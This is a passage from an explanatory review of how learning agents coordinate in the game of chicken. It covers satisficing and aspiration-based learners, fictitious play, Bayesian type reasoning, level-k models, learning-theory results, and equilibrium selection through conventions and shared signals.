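The agents so far had a fixed aspiration level, which the designer had to choose well. An agent can instead start with high aspirations and lower them when its results are disappointing. Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) analysed two players who do this in a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma and coordination games. A dissatisfied player switches with a probability that depends on how far its payoff fell short, and aspirations occasionally change at random. Karandikar and colleagues showed that if aspirations adjust slowly enough and the random changes are rare enough, both players eventually cooperate most of the time.

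The best argument for rules without an opponent model is that two agents that know nothing about each other can reach mutual cooperation, which careful best-responders in a one-off prisoner's dilemma would miss. Izquierdo and colleagues describe mutual cooperation as a common long-run outcome of such rules in chicken and the stag hunt too, and in some settings as the only one. However, the theorems they refer to assume inertia, a bias towards repeating the last action. Macy and Flache's agents have no inertia, so the theorems don't apply to them.

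Crandall and Goodrich (2008), in *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*, study a version called the S-algorithm. An agent repeats its last action if the payoff met its aspiration level and otherwise picks an action at random. It then updates its aspiration level:

new aspiration level = λ × old aspiration level + (1 - λ) × payoff

The closer λ is to 1, the more slowly the aspiration level changes. Crandall and Goodrich analyse the algorithm in situations where an agent sees only its own actions and payoffs. In those situations, an agent can't forecast by counting the other agent's past actions, because it never observes them.

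Suppose two of these agents play the running example, both with a starting aspiration level of 1 and λ = 0.99. At first no outcome satisfies both, and they crash in about three rounds out of eight. Their aspirations reach 0 after about 24 rounds and nine crashes. From then on, mutual yielding satisfies both. After each crash they both choose at random, so they have a one in four chance of both yielding, and then they keep yielding. Each crash also lowers their aspirations by about 0.1, so they get around ten chances before their aspirations fall to -1. The probability that they miss all ten is about 6%.

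If λ is 0.9, a single crash lowers an agent's aspirations by about 1. The drivers may then get only one or two chances before -1 becomes acceptable and one of them settles for yielding permanently. If λ is 0.999, both drivers will almost certainly end up yielding, but they crash about 90 times before their aspirations even reach 0. That many crashes is fine in a simulation, but not for an agent learning on a real road.

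*Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma* (Stimpson and Goodrich) compares this kind of agent with agents that do forecast. In the game, each agent divides units of a resource between itself and the group. Keeping everything is always best for the individual, but all the agents do better if everyone contributes. Payoffs are scaled so that the average is 0 when nobody contributes and 1 when everyone contributes everything.

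Agents that modelled the others' behaviour and tended to choose the action with the higher expected payoff did badly. In groups of five, the average was 0.5 when they chose at random, 0.36 when they gave some weight to expected payoffs, and 0.012 when they followed expected payoffs closely. Agents using Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each action by trial, also usually ended up contributing nothing. Pairs of satisficing agents did much better and usually reached full or nearly full cooperation. Their advantage shrank in larger groups, and with ten agents and a moderate number of options the average approached 0.5, about the same as choosing at random.

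Stimpson and Goodrich's result doesn't show that forecasting is unhelpful in chicken. Their game is a prisoner's dilemma with more players and more options, so keeping everything is dominant and, unlike in chicken, a forecast can't change the best response. They show that the forecast cancels out of their forecasting agents' choice probabilities.

### Opponents that don't follow the same rule

Much of the evidence for cooperation comes from agents playing copies of themselves. Crandall and Goodrich therefore judge an algorithm by two standards. It is secure if its long-run average payoff is almost as high as its maximin against any opponent. It is efficient if copies of it learn to play an outcome that they could not all improve on by more than a small amount.

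Both standards are easy to meet in the running example. A secure agent needs to average only about -1, which it could get by always yielding. The crash is the only outcome that both drivers could improve on, so a pair of agents counts as efficient even if one always yields to the other.

The S-algorithm is likely to meet the first standard against an opponent that never changes its action, if its aspirations start high and fall slowly. Suppose an S-agent with an aspiration level of 0 and λ = 0.99 meets a driver who always goes straight. The S-agent crashes about ten times in 20 rounds before its aspirations fall below -1, after which it yields every time. The other driver loses about 90 in those 20 rounds but then gains 1 per round, so the driver comes out ahead if they meet more than about 90 more times. With λ = 0.999, the driver would need about 900 further meetings. Bullying a slower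 learner therefore causes the bully larger losses, but the learner also crashes more often.

An opponent that adapts can do more damage. Crandall and Goodrich demonstrate one method, which they call pumping, in a zero-sum game where the S-agent can guarantee itself 2 by playing its safe action. The opponent first gives the S-agent good payoffs, which raise its aspirations until the safe action no longer satisfies it. When the S-agent tries its other action, the opponent makes sure the S-agent gets -9. The S-agent's aspirations fall, it returns to the safe action, and the opponent starts again.

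In that demonstration, the opponent could see the S-agent's aspirations and its next action. WoLF-PHC, a standard learning algorithm, had no such access in a slightly larger game. It still learned to hold the S-agent below its guaranteed payoff when λ was 0.99. It failed when λ was 0.999, although Crandall and Goodrich think it might have succeeded with different settings.

They therefore developed SALT, a version of the S-algorithm that occasionally shifts its aspirations and learns which shifts lead to high payoffs. They prove that SALT is secure in every game of this kind, whatever the other agents do, and report that copies of it are efficient in most games. An agent can get this protection without modelling its opponent. In chicken, though, a stubborn opponent can still take 1 in every round while the agent gets -1.

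*When aspiring and rational agents strive to coordinate* (Roy, 2007) studies repeated play between an aspiration-driven player and a best-responder, who optimises for the current round. They play a game of common interest, in which both prefer the same outcome. The only lasting outcomes are the game's two equilibria. If the best-responder sometimes makes small mistakes, the players reach the better equilibrium most of the time, provided that aspirations change fast enough. If only the aspiration-driven player makes mistakes, the players are bound to coordinate, however fast or slowly aspirations change.

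Chicken has no outcome that both players like best, so Roy's result doesn't carry over. Suppose B always gives its best response to what A did in the previous round, and A follows win-stay, lose-shift. Both start by going straight. If A's aspiration level is -0.5, the rounds run as follows:

1. They crash. A switches to yielding, and B yields because A has just gone straight.
2. Both yield. A is satisfied and stays, but B goes straight because A has just yielded.
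3. A gets -1 and switches to going straight. B sees that A yielded and goes straight again, so they crash and return to the start.

A averages about -3.7 and B averages -3. Two agents like A would have stayed at mutual yielding, but B always leaves it. With an aspiration level of 0.5, A crashes every second round, as it does against a copy of itself. With an aspiration level of -5, A accepts -1 in the third round and yields from then on, while B gets 1. From this start, A can settle into an equilibrium with a best-responder only by accepting the worse side of it.

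### When the second-best reply is good enough

Satisficing can also mean choosing one of one's best few actions. Pradelski and Tarbush (2025), in *Satisficing Equilibrium*, give each agent i a number k_i and call an outcome a satisficing equilibrium if every agent's action is among its top k_i replies to what the others actually do. If k_i is 1 for everyone, this is a Nash equilibrium without randomising. If k_i is 2, agent i may also play its second-best reply.

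Pradelski and Tarbush show that this small relaxation makes equilibria much easier to find. When there are many players, about 37% of games have no Nash equilibrium without randomising, but almost all have a satisficing equilibrium, in which every agent but one plays a best response and the remaining agent plays its best or second-best reply. They also show that if agents keep choosing among their top k replies to the current outcome, where k is at least 2, play converges to such an equilibrium in almost all large games.

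Chicken doesn't need the relaxation, since it already has two Nash equilibria without randomising, and with only two actions the relaxation is too permissive. Each driver has just two replies, so both are in the top two. If k is 2 for both drivers, every outcome is a satisficing equilibrium. This includes the crash, because going straight is still the second-best reply to a driver who goes straight, even though it is also the worst. If k is 2 for only one driver, the other still has to play a best response, and only the two Nash equilibria qualify.

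Adding an action can exclude the crash. Suppose each driver can also brake late, with a payoff of -4 against a driver who goes straight. Going straight then ranks third against that driver, behind yielding and braking late, so the crash no longer qualifies when k is 2. If the added action is instead to accelerate, with a payoff of -12 against a driver who goes straight, going straight ranks second again and the crash qualifies.

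The ranking does not reflect how large the payoffs are, so the crash would still qualify in the two-action game if its payoff were -1,000. An agent with an aspiration level of -5 would reject it in either case. An agent can also compare its payoff with an aspiration level without knowing that anyone else is involved, but it has to know what the other driver did to rank its replies.

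## Forecasting what the other agent will do

An agent that can see the other driver's past moves can use them to predict the next one. In the running example, the agent should go straight only if its forecast p, the probability that the other driver goes straight, is below 0.1.

Albrecht and Stone sort methods for modelling opponents into seven families. The table covers the four approaches that matter most in chicken, starting with the one that requires the least information about the other agent. The other families include plan recognition, which infers an agent's goal from a sequence of its actions, and group modelling, which predicts what a team will do together.

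| Approach | Input | Update | Main cost | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting past actions | The other agent's actions so far | Add one to the count for the action just seen | Many rounds of observation | The forecast is right on average but wrong in the rounds that matter |
| Weighing a list of types | A list of possible behaviours, each with a starting probability | Bayes' rule after each action | Writing or learning the list | The agent becomes certain of a type that predicts badly |
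| Reasoning about the other's reasoning | Both agents' payoffs and an assumed depth of reasoning | Simulate the other agent's choice | Computation that multiplies with depth | The agent is wrong whenever the other reasons to an unexpected depth |
| Learning a policy from data | Records of earlier encounters | Fit a model, usually before the encounter | A large set of records | The forecast works for familiar drivers and fails for new ones |

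### Counting past actions

In fictitious play, a method from 1951, an agent counts how often the other agent has taken each action, uses those frequencies as its forecast, and plays its best response to that forecast. *Learning Mixed Equilibria* (Fudenberg and Kreps, 1992) also gives each player starting weights, which work like observations made before the first round.

Suppose A starts with a weight of 1 on B going straight and 4 on B yielding. A's first forecast of the probability that B goes straight is 1/5, so A yields. If B yields every time, the forecast falls to 1/6, then 1/7, and reaches 1/11 after six rounds. This is just below the threshold, so A starts going straight.

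This method assumes that B draws its action from the same probabilities every round. If that is true, A will eventually play its best response, as *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (2014) points out. But this can take a long time if B's true probability of going straight is close to 0.1. After 150 rounds against a driver who goes straight 12% of the time, there is still about a one in five chance that A's forecast is below 0.1 and A wrongly goes straight.

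A simple count also misses patterns. If B alternates between going straight and yielding, the proportion of rounds in which B went straight settles at 0.5, so A always yields and averages -0.5. A could instead keep one count for rounds after B went straight and another for rounds after B yielded. A would then predict B perfectly, go straight whenever B was about to yield, and average 0.

Deciding how much history to use is difficult. Each round of chicken has four possible outcomes, so an agent that conditions its forecast on the last five rounds needs 4^5 = 1,024 separate counts, most of which will stay near zero for a long time. Albrecht and Stone describe methods for finding the shortest history that predicts about as well as a longer one. They also describe giving recent actions more weight, which helps if B's behaviour changes but means A bases each forecast on less evidence.

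### Two counting agents in lockstep

Now suppose both drivers use fictitious play and start with a weight of 0 on the other going straight and 1 on the other yielding. In the first round each forecasts that the other will yield, so both go straight and crash. Each then forecasts a probability of 1/2 that the other will go straight, so both yield. As they keep yielding, this probability falls until it reaches 1/11 in round 11, when both go straight again. From then on they crash once every ten rounds and yield in the other nine (assuming they yield when the forecast is exactly 0.1).

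Each agent averages -1, compared with -0.1 in the mixed equilibrium. A driver who gave way to a bully in every round would also average -1.

Each agent's forecast that the other will go straight approaches 0.1, and each does go straight in 10% of rounds, so checking the forecasts alone would reveal no error. But both agents go straight in the same rounds. Whenever A goes straight because it forecasts that B will probably yield, B goes straight too.

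*On the Approximation Performance of Fictitious Play in Finite Games* (2011) gives the general reason, which is that the two players choose the same action at every step in a game that looks the same from both sides. *On the Fictitious Play and Channel Selection Games* (2010) describes a similar problem with two radio transmitters choosing between two channels. If their starting beliefs lead both to the same channel, they can keep switching together forever, while each one's beliefs converge to a 50% chance that the other is on each channel.

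Lockstep is consistent with the convergence theorems for fictitious play. According to *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample* (2022), fictitious play was already known to converge to a Nash equilibrium in two-player games with two actions each, although *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* points to an exception. Convergence here means that the frequencies of the players' actions approach an equilibrium, and those of the two drivers above do approach the mixed equilibrium. Fudenberg and Kreps argue that this is the wrong standard, because players who choose independently can still end up with correlated actions. They propose requiring the players' intended behaviour to converge in each round. *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* also rejects convergence of beliefs as a test for coordination games.

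There are several ways to break the lockstep:

- **Different starting weights.** If B starts with a weight of 2 on A yielding instead of 1, the drivers crash once. In round 10, B's forecast is 1/11 and A's is still 1/10, so B goes straight while A yields. Each then sees evidence that supports what it just did, and they never crash again. *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample* uses random starts to fix a different failure, in which play cycles through longer and longer runs of the same actions.
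- **Randomising.** *Strong Convergence to Mixed Equilibria in Fictitious Play* (2015) adapts the method so that the players' strategies in each round converge to equilibrium, as well as their long-run frequencies. Two drivers who reached the mixed equilibrium in this way would crash in 1% of rounds instead of 10%.
- **Counting by one's own action.** An agent can keep separate counts for the rounds in which it went straight and those in which it yielded. After the first crash, both agents expect a high chance of another crash if they go straight, so they keep yielding and get 0. But they never find out whether the other would now yield to them.

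A shorter memory makes things worse. If the drivers remember only the last five rounds, they yield for five rounds after each crash, then forget it and crash again. They crash every sixth round and average about -1.7.

*Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* concludes that miscoordination remains a general problem for fictitious play, especially between copies of the same agent and in games that reward players for doing different things. In other games, fictitious play can do at least as well as equilibrium. *Payoff Performance of Fictitious Play* (2013) constructs a game in which fictitious play leaves both players permanently worse off than at equilibrium. It conjectures that this is rare in games with a single equilibrium where players randomise over all their actions. Chicken has three equilibria, so the conjecture doesn't cover it.

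### Weighing a list of types

An agent can learn faster if it already has a good idea of the kinds of driver it might meet. In type-based reasoning, the agent starts with a list of possible behaviours, called types, and a prior probability for each. A type can be any rule that turns the history of play into action probabilities. A domain expert can write the types by hand, or the agent can learn them from previous opponents.

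Suppose A considers two types. A stubborn driver goes straight 90% of the time, and an accommodating driver goes straight 5% of the time. A's prior probability that B is stubborn is 0.2. Its forecast is the average of the two types' predictions, weighted by their probabilities:

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22

This is above 0.1, so A yields. If A then sees B yield, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that B is stubborn:

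(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.026

The forecast falls to about 0.07, and A goes straight in the next round. If A had seen B go straight instead, the probability that B is stubborn would have risen to about 0.82 and the forecast to about 0.75.

| What A has seen | Probability that B is stubborn | Forecast | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | 0.22 | Yield |
| B yielded | 0.03 | 0.07 | Go straight |
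| B went straight | 0.82 | 0.75 | Yield |
| B went straight, then yielded | 0.32 | 0.32 | Yield |
| B went straight, then yielded twice | 0.05 | 0.09 | Go straight |

A changed its action after one observation, whereas the counting agent with weights of 1 and 4 needed six. In this game A can also learn about B without taking a risk, because A sees what B does even when A yields. In other games, an agent may have to try a risky action to find out which type it faces. Albrecht and Stone warn that such experiments can change the other agent's behaviour in unintended ways. Some agents deliberately choose actions to steer what the other agent learns.

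### When the right type is missing

Suppose B goes straight 30% of the time, so neither type describes it. The odds that B is stubborn rise by a factor of 18 (0.9 / 0.05) each time it goes straight and fall by a factor of 9.5 (0.95 / 0.1) each time it yields. In ten typical rounds, B goes straight three times and yields seven times, which divides the odds by about 1,200.

So A becomes almost certain that B is accommodating. Its forecast of the chance that B goes straight settles near 0.05, so A goes straight and averages -2.3, when yielding would have averaged -0.3. A makes the same mistake with any driver who goes straight between 10% and about 44% of the time. More data doesn't help, because A only learns which of its two types fits better, and "accommodating" is the better fit.

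Albrecht and Stone identify this as a basic limitation of the approach. Bayes' rule only compares the types on the list with each other, so it can't reveal that all of them are wrong. An agent can check for this by testing whether its favoured type fits what it has seen. If B goes straight six times in 20 rounds, A should doubt that B is accommodating, because an accommodating driver would go straight that often in only about one in 3,000 such runs. A can then fall back on always yielding, or add a type that learns B's behaviour by counting B's past choices.

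A more cautious agent can also allow for error in every forecast. One method that Albrecht and Stone describe considers every opponent within a fixed margin of the observed frequency and prepares for the worst one. With an observed frequency of 0.06 and a margin of 0.05, the worst case is 0.11, so A yields. With a margin of zero, A relies entirely on the observed frequency, and with a large enough margin it always yields.

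The missing type may be another learner. Suppose both drivers use the two types above with the same prior. In the first round both yield, and each concludes that the other is probably accommodating. In the second round both go straight and crash. Each now thinks the other may well be stubborn, so both yield in the third round. This reassures them enough that both go straight in the fourth and crash again. In the long run they crash in about 44% of rounds and their average payoff is -4.4, much worse than that of the two counting agents.

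Both agents update correctly on their own assumptions, but each agent's list of possible drivers leaves out drivers like itself. The stubborn and accommodating drivers on A's list ignore what A does, while the real B changes its behaviour after every round.

### Reasoning about the other's reasoning

A can also forecast B's action by working out what it would make sense for B to choose. This requires an idea of what B expects A to do, which may depend on what B thinks A expects, and so on. Level-k models end this chain with a level-0 player, who doesn't reason about others and usually chooses at random. A level-1 player chooses the best response to a level-0 player, a level-2 player chooses the best response to a level-1 player, and so on.

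In the running example, a level-1 agent expects a 50% chance that the other driver will go straight, so it yields. A level-2 agent expects the other driver to yield, so it goes straight. A level-3 agent expects the other driver to go straight, so it yields. This alternation continues at higher levels, with odd-level agents yielding and even-level agents going straight.

Two level-2 agents therefore crash and get -10 each, because each has modelled the other as a level-1 driver. Giving both agents an extra level of reasoning makes them safe again, and a further level makes them crash again. One agent must reason to an odd level and the other to an even level for exactly one of them to yield.

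Every prediction also depends on what one assumes about level 0. If level-0 drivers always yield instead of choosing at random, odd levels go straight and even levels yield.

Small errors by the opponent can also change an agent's best response. Wright and Leyton-Brown define a noisy best response, in which a player chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(λ × expected payoff), so a larger λ means fewer mistakes. A level-1 driver assumes a random opponent, against whom going straight averages -4.5 and yielding averages -0.5. With λ = 1, a noisy level-1 driver goes straight about 2% of the time, and a level-2 agent should still go straight. With λ = 0.5, the level-1 driver goes straight about 12% of the time, and the level-2 agent should yield.

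In cognitive hierarchy models, a player at level k responds to a mix of all the lower levels, in proportion to how common they are, rather than only to level k - 1. Albrecht and Stone report that Camerer and colleagues fitted such a model to data on human play and found an average depth of about 1.5. In that model, the levels follow a Poisson distribution, which makes very high levels rare.

With that average, a level-2 player in the running example expects a 40% chance of meeting a level-0 driver and a 60% chance of meeting a level-1 driver. It forecasts a 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 chance that the other driver will go straight, so it yields. All higher levels also yield, because level-0 drivers make up more than a fifth of the drivers they expect to meet. With an average depth of 3, level-0 drivers are rarer, so a level-3 player forecasts a chance of about 0.06 and goes straight. Two level-3 players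 who meet will therefore crash.

An agent can also be unsure how the other agent reasons. *Networks of Influence Diagrams* (Gal and Pfeffer, 2008) describes a way to represent several possible models of an opponent, each of which may contain models of other agents. In one example, two baseball managers have received public advice from experts. Each thinks there is a 70% chance that the other will follow the advice and a 30% chance that the other will play a best response to their own beliefs. In chicken, an agent that is sure B is at level 1 or level 2, but not which, should go straight only if it gives level 2 a probability below 0.1.

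Gal and Pfeffer used their method to build a rock-paper-scissors player that beat the top programs from a competition without knowing their strategies in advance. However, the computation grows quickly with the number of levels of nested modelling. To predict B, agent A must solve B's decision problem under every model of B it considers, and each of those may require solving A's own problem under every model of A that B considers. Albrecht and Stone cite experiments with repeated rock-paper-scissors and negotiation in which going deeper than two levels brought no significant benefit.

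### Learning a policy from data

If a designer has records of many earlier encounters, an agent can learn to predict drivers without assuming that they are rational or belong to a short list of types. The designer fits a model, such as a decision tree or a neural network, to the records. The model may predict the next action directly or put the driver in a class. For example, Albrecht and Stone describe a study of the strategy game StarCraft in which researchers labelled each recording of an expert player with one of six strategies. They then trained models to recognise the strategy from when the player first built each kind of unit.

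An accurate model can still be useless. Suppose that 20% of drivers always go straight and the rest always yield, and that the agent should yield whenever the other driver has more than a 10% chance of going straight. A classifier labels half of the drivers who go straight as aggressive and everyone else as defensive. It labels 90% of drivers correctly. But 10 of every 90 drivers it calls defensive go straight, which is 11%, so the agent should still yield to everyone, as it would without the classifier. The labels become useful only once the classifier identifies more than about 56% of the drivers who go straight.

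A designer also has to ask whether future drivers will resemble those in the records. A model trained on a road where 2% of drivers go straight may keep forecasting 2% after the mix of drivers has changed. Albrecht and Stone note that agents usually can't easily update a classifier during an encounter. An agent can reduce this problem by combining methods. For instance, it can use learned policies as its starting types and build a new type by counting the current driver's actions.

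### Forecasts from a few past encounters

When drivers meet a different opponent each time, they can't build up a record of that opponent. They may instead observe a few drivers and assume that the next one will behave similarly. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2022), in *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games*, studied what happens when a whole population does this. (Hawk-dove is another name for chicken.)

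In their model, two large groups, such as northbound and southbound drivers, meet each other. From time to time, new drivers replace old ones. Each new driver observes the actions of k drivers from the other group, chooses the best response to that sample and keeps to it. The running example is one of their games, with 10 added to every payoff and the result divided by 10.

If new drivers know exactly what share of the other group goes straight, the population almost always reaches a convention in which one group goes straight and the other yields. Arigapudi and colleagues cite two experiments in which people who could see the exact payoff of each action reached such a convention.

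Small samples can prevent this. Suppose half of new drivers observe one driver and half observe nine. Those who observe one driver do the opposite of what that driver did. Those who observe nine go straight only if all nine yielded, because even one in nine going straight is above the threshold of 0.1.

A population may start near the convention in which northbound drivers go straight and southbound drivers yield, with a few exceptions on each side. Northbound newcomers observe nine southbound drivers and yield if any of them goes straight. Southbound newcomers observe only one northbound driver and go straight if that driver yields. Exceptions on each side therefore create more exceptions on the other, and the convention breaks down.

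The population instead settles where the share going straight, p, satisfies

p = ½(1 - p) + ½(1 - p)^9

which gives p of about 0.34. Drivers crash in about 12% of encounters and average about -1.2, compared with 1% and -0.1 in the mixed equilibrium. Most of the drivers who go straight are those who observed only one other driver.

This outcome depends on drivers having samples of different sizes. Arigapudi and colleagues prove that if everyone's sample is the same size, and at least two, the population almost always reaches a convention. They also show that the inefficient mix can be stable when most drivers know the true shares and only a small minority relies on small samples, provided the payoffs favour one action strongly enough. They found a similar effect when newcomers compare the payoffs that others received from each action.

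### What learning theory guarantees

Under some conditions, agents are certain to learn to predict each other. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) considers players who repeat a game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, begins with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses the strategy that is best given its beliefs. A strategy here covers the whole repeated game, so it can include rules for learning, punishing or taking turns.

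The key condition is that the players' beliefs contain a "grain of truth". In the two-player version, Kalai and Lehrer define this as giving positive probability to the strategy the other player has actually chosen. If both players meet this condition, they eventually predict future play accurately and play a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

A's prior for B's true type can be small. If B is the stubborn type and A's prior for that type is only one in a thousand, A will put the probability at about 85% after seeing B go straight three times. But if the prior is zero, no amount of evidence can raise it.

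The two kinds of learner that kept crashing don't meet the condition. A counting agent assumes that the other driver acts on fixed odds, so it gives zero probability to the driver going straight in every tenth round and no others, forever. The agents with two types gave zero probability to meeting a learner.

A designer cannot easily fix this by adding learners to the list. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) shows that in a large class of repeated games, no beliefs can meet three conditions at once: the players can learn to predict the strategies in some set, their own best strategies belong to that set, and the set is reasonably diverse.

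For example, the two-type agent's list contains two fixed behaviours, but its best response to that list is to watch the other driver and adapt, which is not on the list. If we add this adaptive rule as a third type, the best response to the longer list may be another rule that is not on it.

*Impossibility of predicting* (2012) describes very simple games in which rational players who lack full information about the game almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately, and almost never come close to a Nash equilibrium.

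*The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) offers a partial way around Nachbar's result. Players can reach equilibrium if they are able to learn optimal play, even if they can't learn every strategy the other might use. Norman shows that beliefs can meet this weaker requirement in an important class of games that includes coordination games. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) explains that the players have to predict and respond well only along the path that play actually takes, not after every history that might have occurred.

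The impossibility remains in what Norman calls MM* games. To check whether a game belongs to this class, we compare two payoffs for each player:

- The maximin, or guaranteed payoff, now allowing the player to randomise. In the running example it is still -1.
- The payoff from choosing the best single action when the other player sees it and gives its own best response. If that player has several best responses, we assume the one that is worst for the player who moved first. In the running example this payoff is 1, because B yields if it sees A go straight.

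A game is MM* if every player's maximin, the average payoff it can guarantee itself, is higher than the best payoff it can get when the opponent sees its move and responds optimally. Rock-paper-scissors is MM* because a player can guarantee an average of 0 by randomising but always loses if the opponent sees its move. In chicken the maximin is the lower of the two payoffs, so being seen doesn't put a player at this disadvantage.

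Kang uses these ideas to study language-model agents and proves that agents that look only one round ahead eventually come close to an equilibrium of the single-round game if they learn to predict each other's next action and respond to it. In chicken, that equilibrium could have either driver yielding, or both randomising and occasionally crashing. The result does not limit how many times they crash before they get there.

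## Agreeing on which equilibrium to play

Two agents can both work out the equilibria of chicken correctly and still fail to coordinate. Each prefers the equilibrium in which it goes straight and the other swerves, but if both go straight, they crash.

A tie-breaking rule that uses only the payoffs can't determine which driver goes straight. The payoffs are symmetric, so two drivers that apply the same rule will go straight with the same probability. The only equilibrium in which their probabilities are equal is the mixed one, in which they can still crash. To agree on which of them goes straight, they need information that isn't in the payoffs.

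### Agents from different designers

Suppose two car makers want their cars to share the road fairly, and the same cars meet repeatedly. The first maker trains its cars so that the northbound car goes straight in odd-numbered meetings and the southbound car goes straight in even-numbered ones. The second maker does the reverse. When two cars from the same maker meet, each averages 0 and neither gains by breaking the pattern. But when a northbound car from the first maker meets a southbound car from the second, both go straight in odd-numbered meetings and both yield in even-numbered ones, so each averages -5.

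Game theorists call this the equilibrium selection problem. It arises here even though the makers agree on what is fair, and neither would find anything wrong by testing its own cars against each other. Repeated play also gives them far more equilibria to choose from. If players are patient enough, they can sustain almost any achievable pair of average payoffs in which each gets more than -1, by threatening to punish anyone who deviates.

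Separately built agents may also start with different beliefs. Suppose A can't see whether B is driving an ordinary car or the tank from earlier, in which going straight is its dominant strategy. If both agents put the chance of a tank at 20%, A should yield, because B goes straight at least 20% of the time. B can work this out, so it goes straight in either vehicle, and they don't crash. If both put the chance at 2%, there is also an equilibrium in which A goes straight and B yields unless it is in a tank.

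Now suppose A uses 2%, B uses 20%, and each assumes that the other shares its figure. A goes straight, expecting B to yield if it has an ordinary car. B has an ordinary car but goes straight, expecting A to yield. They crash, although both figures might be reasonable guesses. Game theorists usually avoid this problem, called the prior selection problem, by assuming that the players share a prior, but two designers who have never spoken have no particular reason to choose the same one.

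The agents can't solve this by announcing their estimates and averaging them, because A gains if B believes that A thinks tanks are rare, and B gains from the opposite. The designers could instead agree in advance on how to calculate the estimate from data both agents have seen. The designers may disagree about which arrangement is fair, but both would prefer some arrangement to a crash.

### Whether to expect equilibrium play

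In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, an essay on bargaining between advanced AI systems, DiGiovanni argues that researchers shouldn't simply predict that such systems will play a Nash equilibrium. That prediction assumes the agents forecast each other well enough to choose best responses.

Rationality doesn't guarantee that players of chicken will agree on an equilibrium. A may go straight because it thinks B will yield, and it may think so because it believes B expects A to go straight. B can reason the same way about A. A rational driver could hold any of these beliefs, but if both drivers reason this way, they crash. DiGiovanni quotes the economist David Pearce, who raised this objection in 1984. Pearce pointed out that a player can deduce another's strategy by imagining itself in the other's position only if there is a single rational choice.

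DiGiovanni considers three defences of the equilibrium prediction:

- **Agents can learn from each other's past behaviour**, as in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. DiGiovanni answers that an agent's past choices came from beliefs that it has since revised, perhaps when much less was at stake, so it is unclear how to extrapolate from them.
- **Rational agents can predict each other by introspection.** DiGiovanni thinks it more likely that there would be several clusters of agents, each rational in its own way, and that only agents in the same cluster could predict each other accurately from similarity alone.
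- **Real behaviour fits the equilibrium model.** DiGiovanni answers that people routinely depart from it, even in games with few strategies.

An agent may also prefer not to learn the other's plan before settling on its own, because knowing it could leave the agent in a worse equilibrium. DiGiovanni therefore recommends starting with what each agent would plausibly believe about the other, and why, and then working out what that agent would do.

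This argument is most convincing for a rare, high-stakes bargain between agents with many possible strategies. It is weaker for cars that meet thousands of times a day in similar conditions, where past behaviour is better evidence of future behaviour.

Even if equilibria are poor predictions, they show which agreements would hold without enforcement. If two car makers agree that their cars will always yield, either maker can gain 1 per meeting by secretly having its cars go straight. If they agree that the northbound car goes first, neither gains by cheating. DiGiovanni's objection has less force here, because each agent learns from the agreement what to expect from the other.

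The drivers have to trust the agreement, and the northbound driver needs far more trust than the southbound one. The northbound driver should go straight only if it is more than 90% sure that the southbound driver will yield. The southbound driver should yield if it sees more than a 10% chance that the northbound driver will go straight. If both are only moderately confident in the agreement, both yield.

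### A shared signal

In 1974 the mathematician Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium, in which players act on a shared signal and none gains by disobeying it. In chicken, the signal can be a traffic light that shows green to one driver and red to the other, with equal chances. To check that it works, we compare obeying with disobeying, assuming that the other driver obeys:

| Light | What the other driver does | Payoff for obeying | Payoff for disobeying |
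|---|---|---|---|
| Green (go straight) | Yields | 1 | 0 |
| Red (yield) | Goes straight | -1 | -10 |

Obeying is better in both rows, so neither driver gains by ignoring the light. Each driver gets a payoff of 1 in half the cases and -1 in the other half, which averages 0. In the mixed equilibrium they would average -0.1, and the whole difference comes from the crashes that the light prevents.

The light can also show red to both drivers some of the time. A driver who sees red can't be sure that the other has green, but should still yield if the chance of that is at least 10%. The chance is that high as long as both lights are red in no more than 9 out of 11 encounters. At that limit, the outcomes occur in the same proportions as in the mixed equilibrium with the crashes excluded.

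Showing red to both drivers doesn't change the average payoff in the running example, because the combined payoff is 0 whether one driver yields or both do. It does change the average in a game of chicken where two drivers who yield get 6 each, a driver who goes while the other yields gets 7 and leaves the other with 2, and both get 0 in a crash. In that game, an ordinary light that always gives one driver green averages 4.5 per driver, less than the 4.67 from the mixed equilibrium. A light that shows red to both half the time averages 5.25, and the drivers still have no reason to disobey it.

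For the signal to work, both drivers must see it and give it the same meaning. Suppose each independently misreads the light in 1% of encounters, taking red for green or green for red. They crash when the driver with the red light misreads it and the other doesn't, which happens in 0.99% of encounters. Their average payoff is then about -0.1, no better than in the mixed equilibrium. Going on green remains each driver's best choice until each misreads the light more than about 5% of the time, and at that error rate they average -0.5.

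### Conventions and focal points

Drivers can coordinate without a traffic light if they can both see some difference between them, such as who arrived first. They can then follow the convention "whoever arrived first goes". The difference need not affect the payoffs. Biologists describe animals that fight for a territory they already hold but retreat when they are the intruder, even when the territory is worth the same to both. In the running example, the opposite convention, in which the newcomer goes first, would be just as stable as long as both drivers followed it.

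A stable convention can be very unfair. If arrival order decides who goes first, and that order is random, each driver averages 0. If the heavier vehicle always goes first, a lorry driver gets 1 and the driver of a small car gets -1 every time they meet. The car driver still can't gain by disobeying, because he or she would then get -10.

When players have no established convention, they may look for an option that stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa et al., 2026) gives the example of two people who win a prize if they name the same number between 1 and 100. People often choose 1, 50 or 100, although any number would win if both people chose it.

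In Aharon and colleagues' formal version, each player scores every equilibrium by how much it stands out, and the one with the highest score is that player's focal point. Players who score the equilibria differently can have different focal points. They may still agree if there is exactly one equilibrium that no symmetry of the game turns into another.

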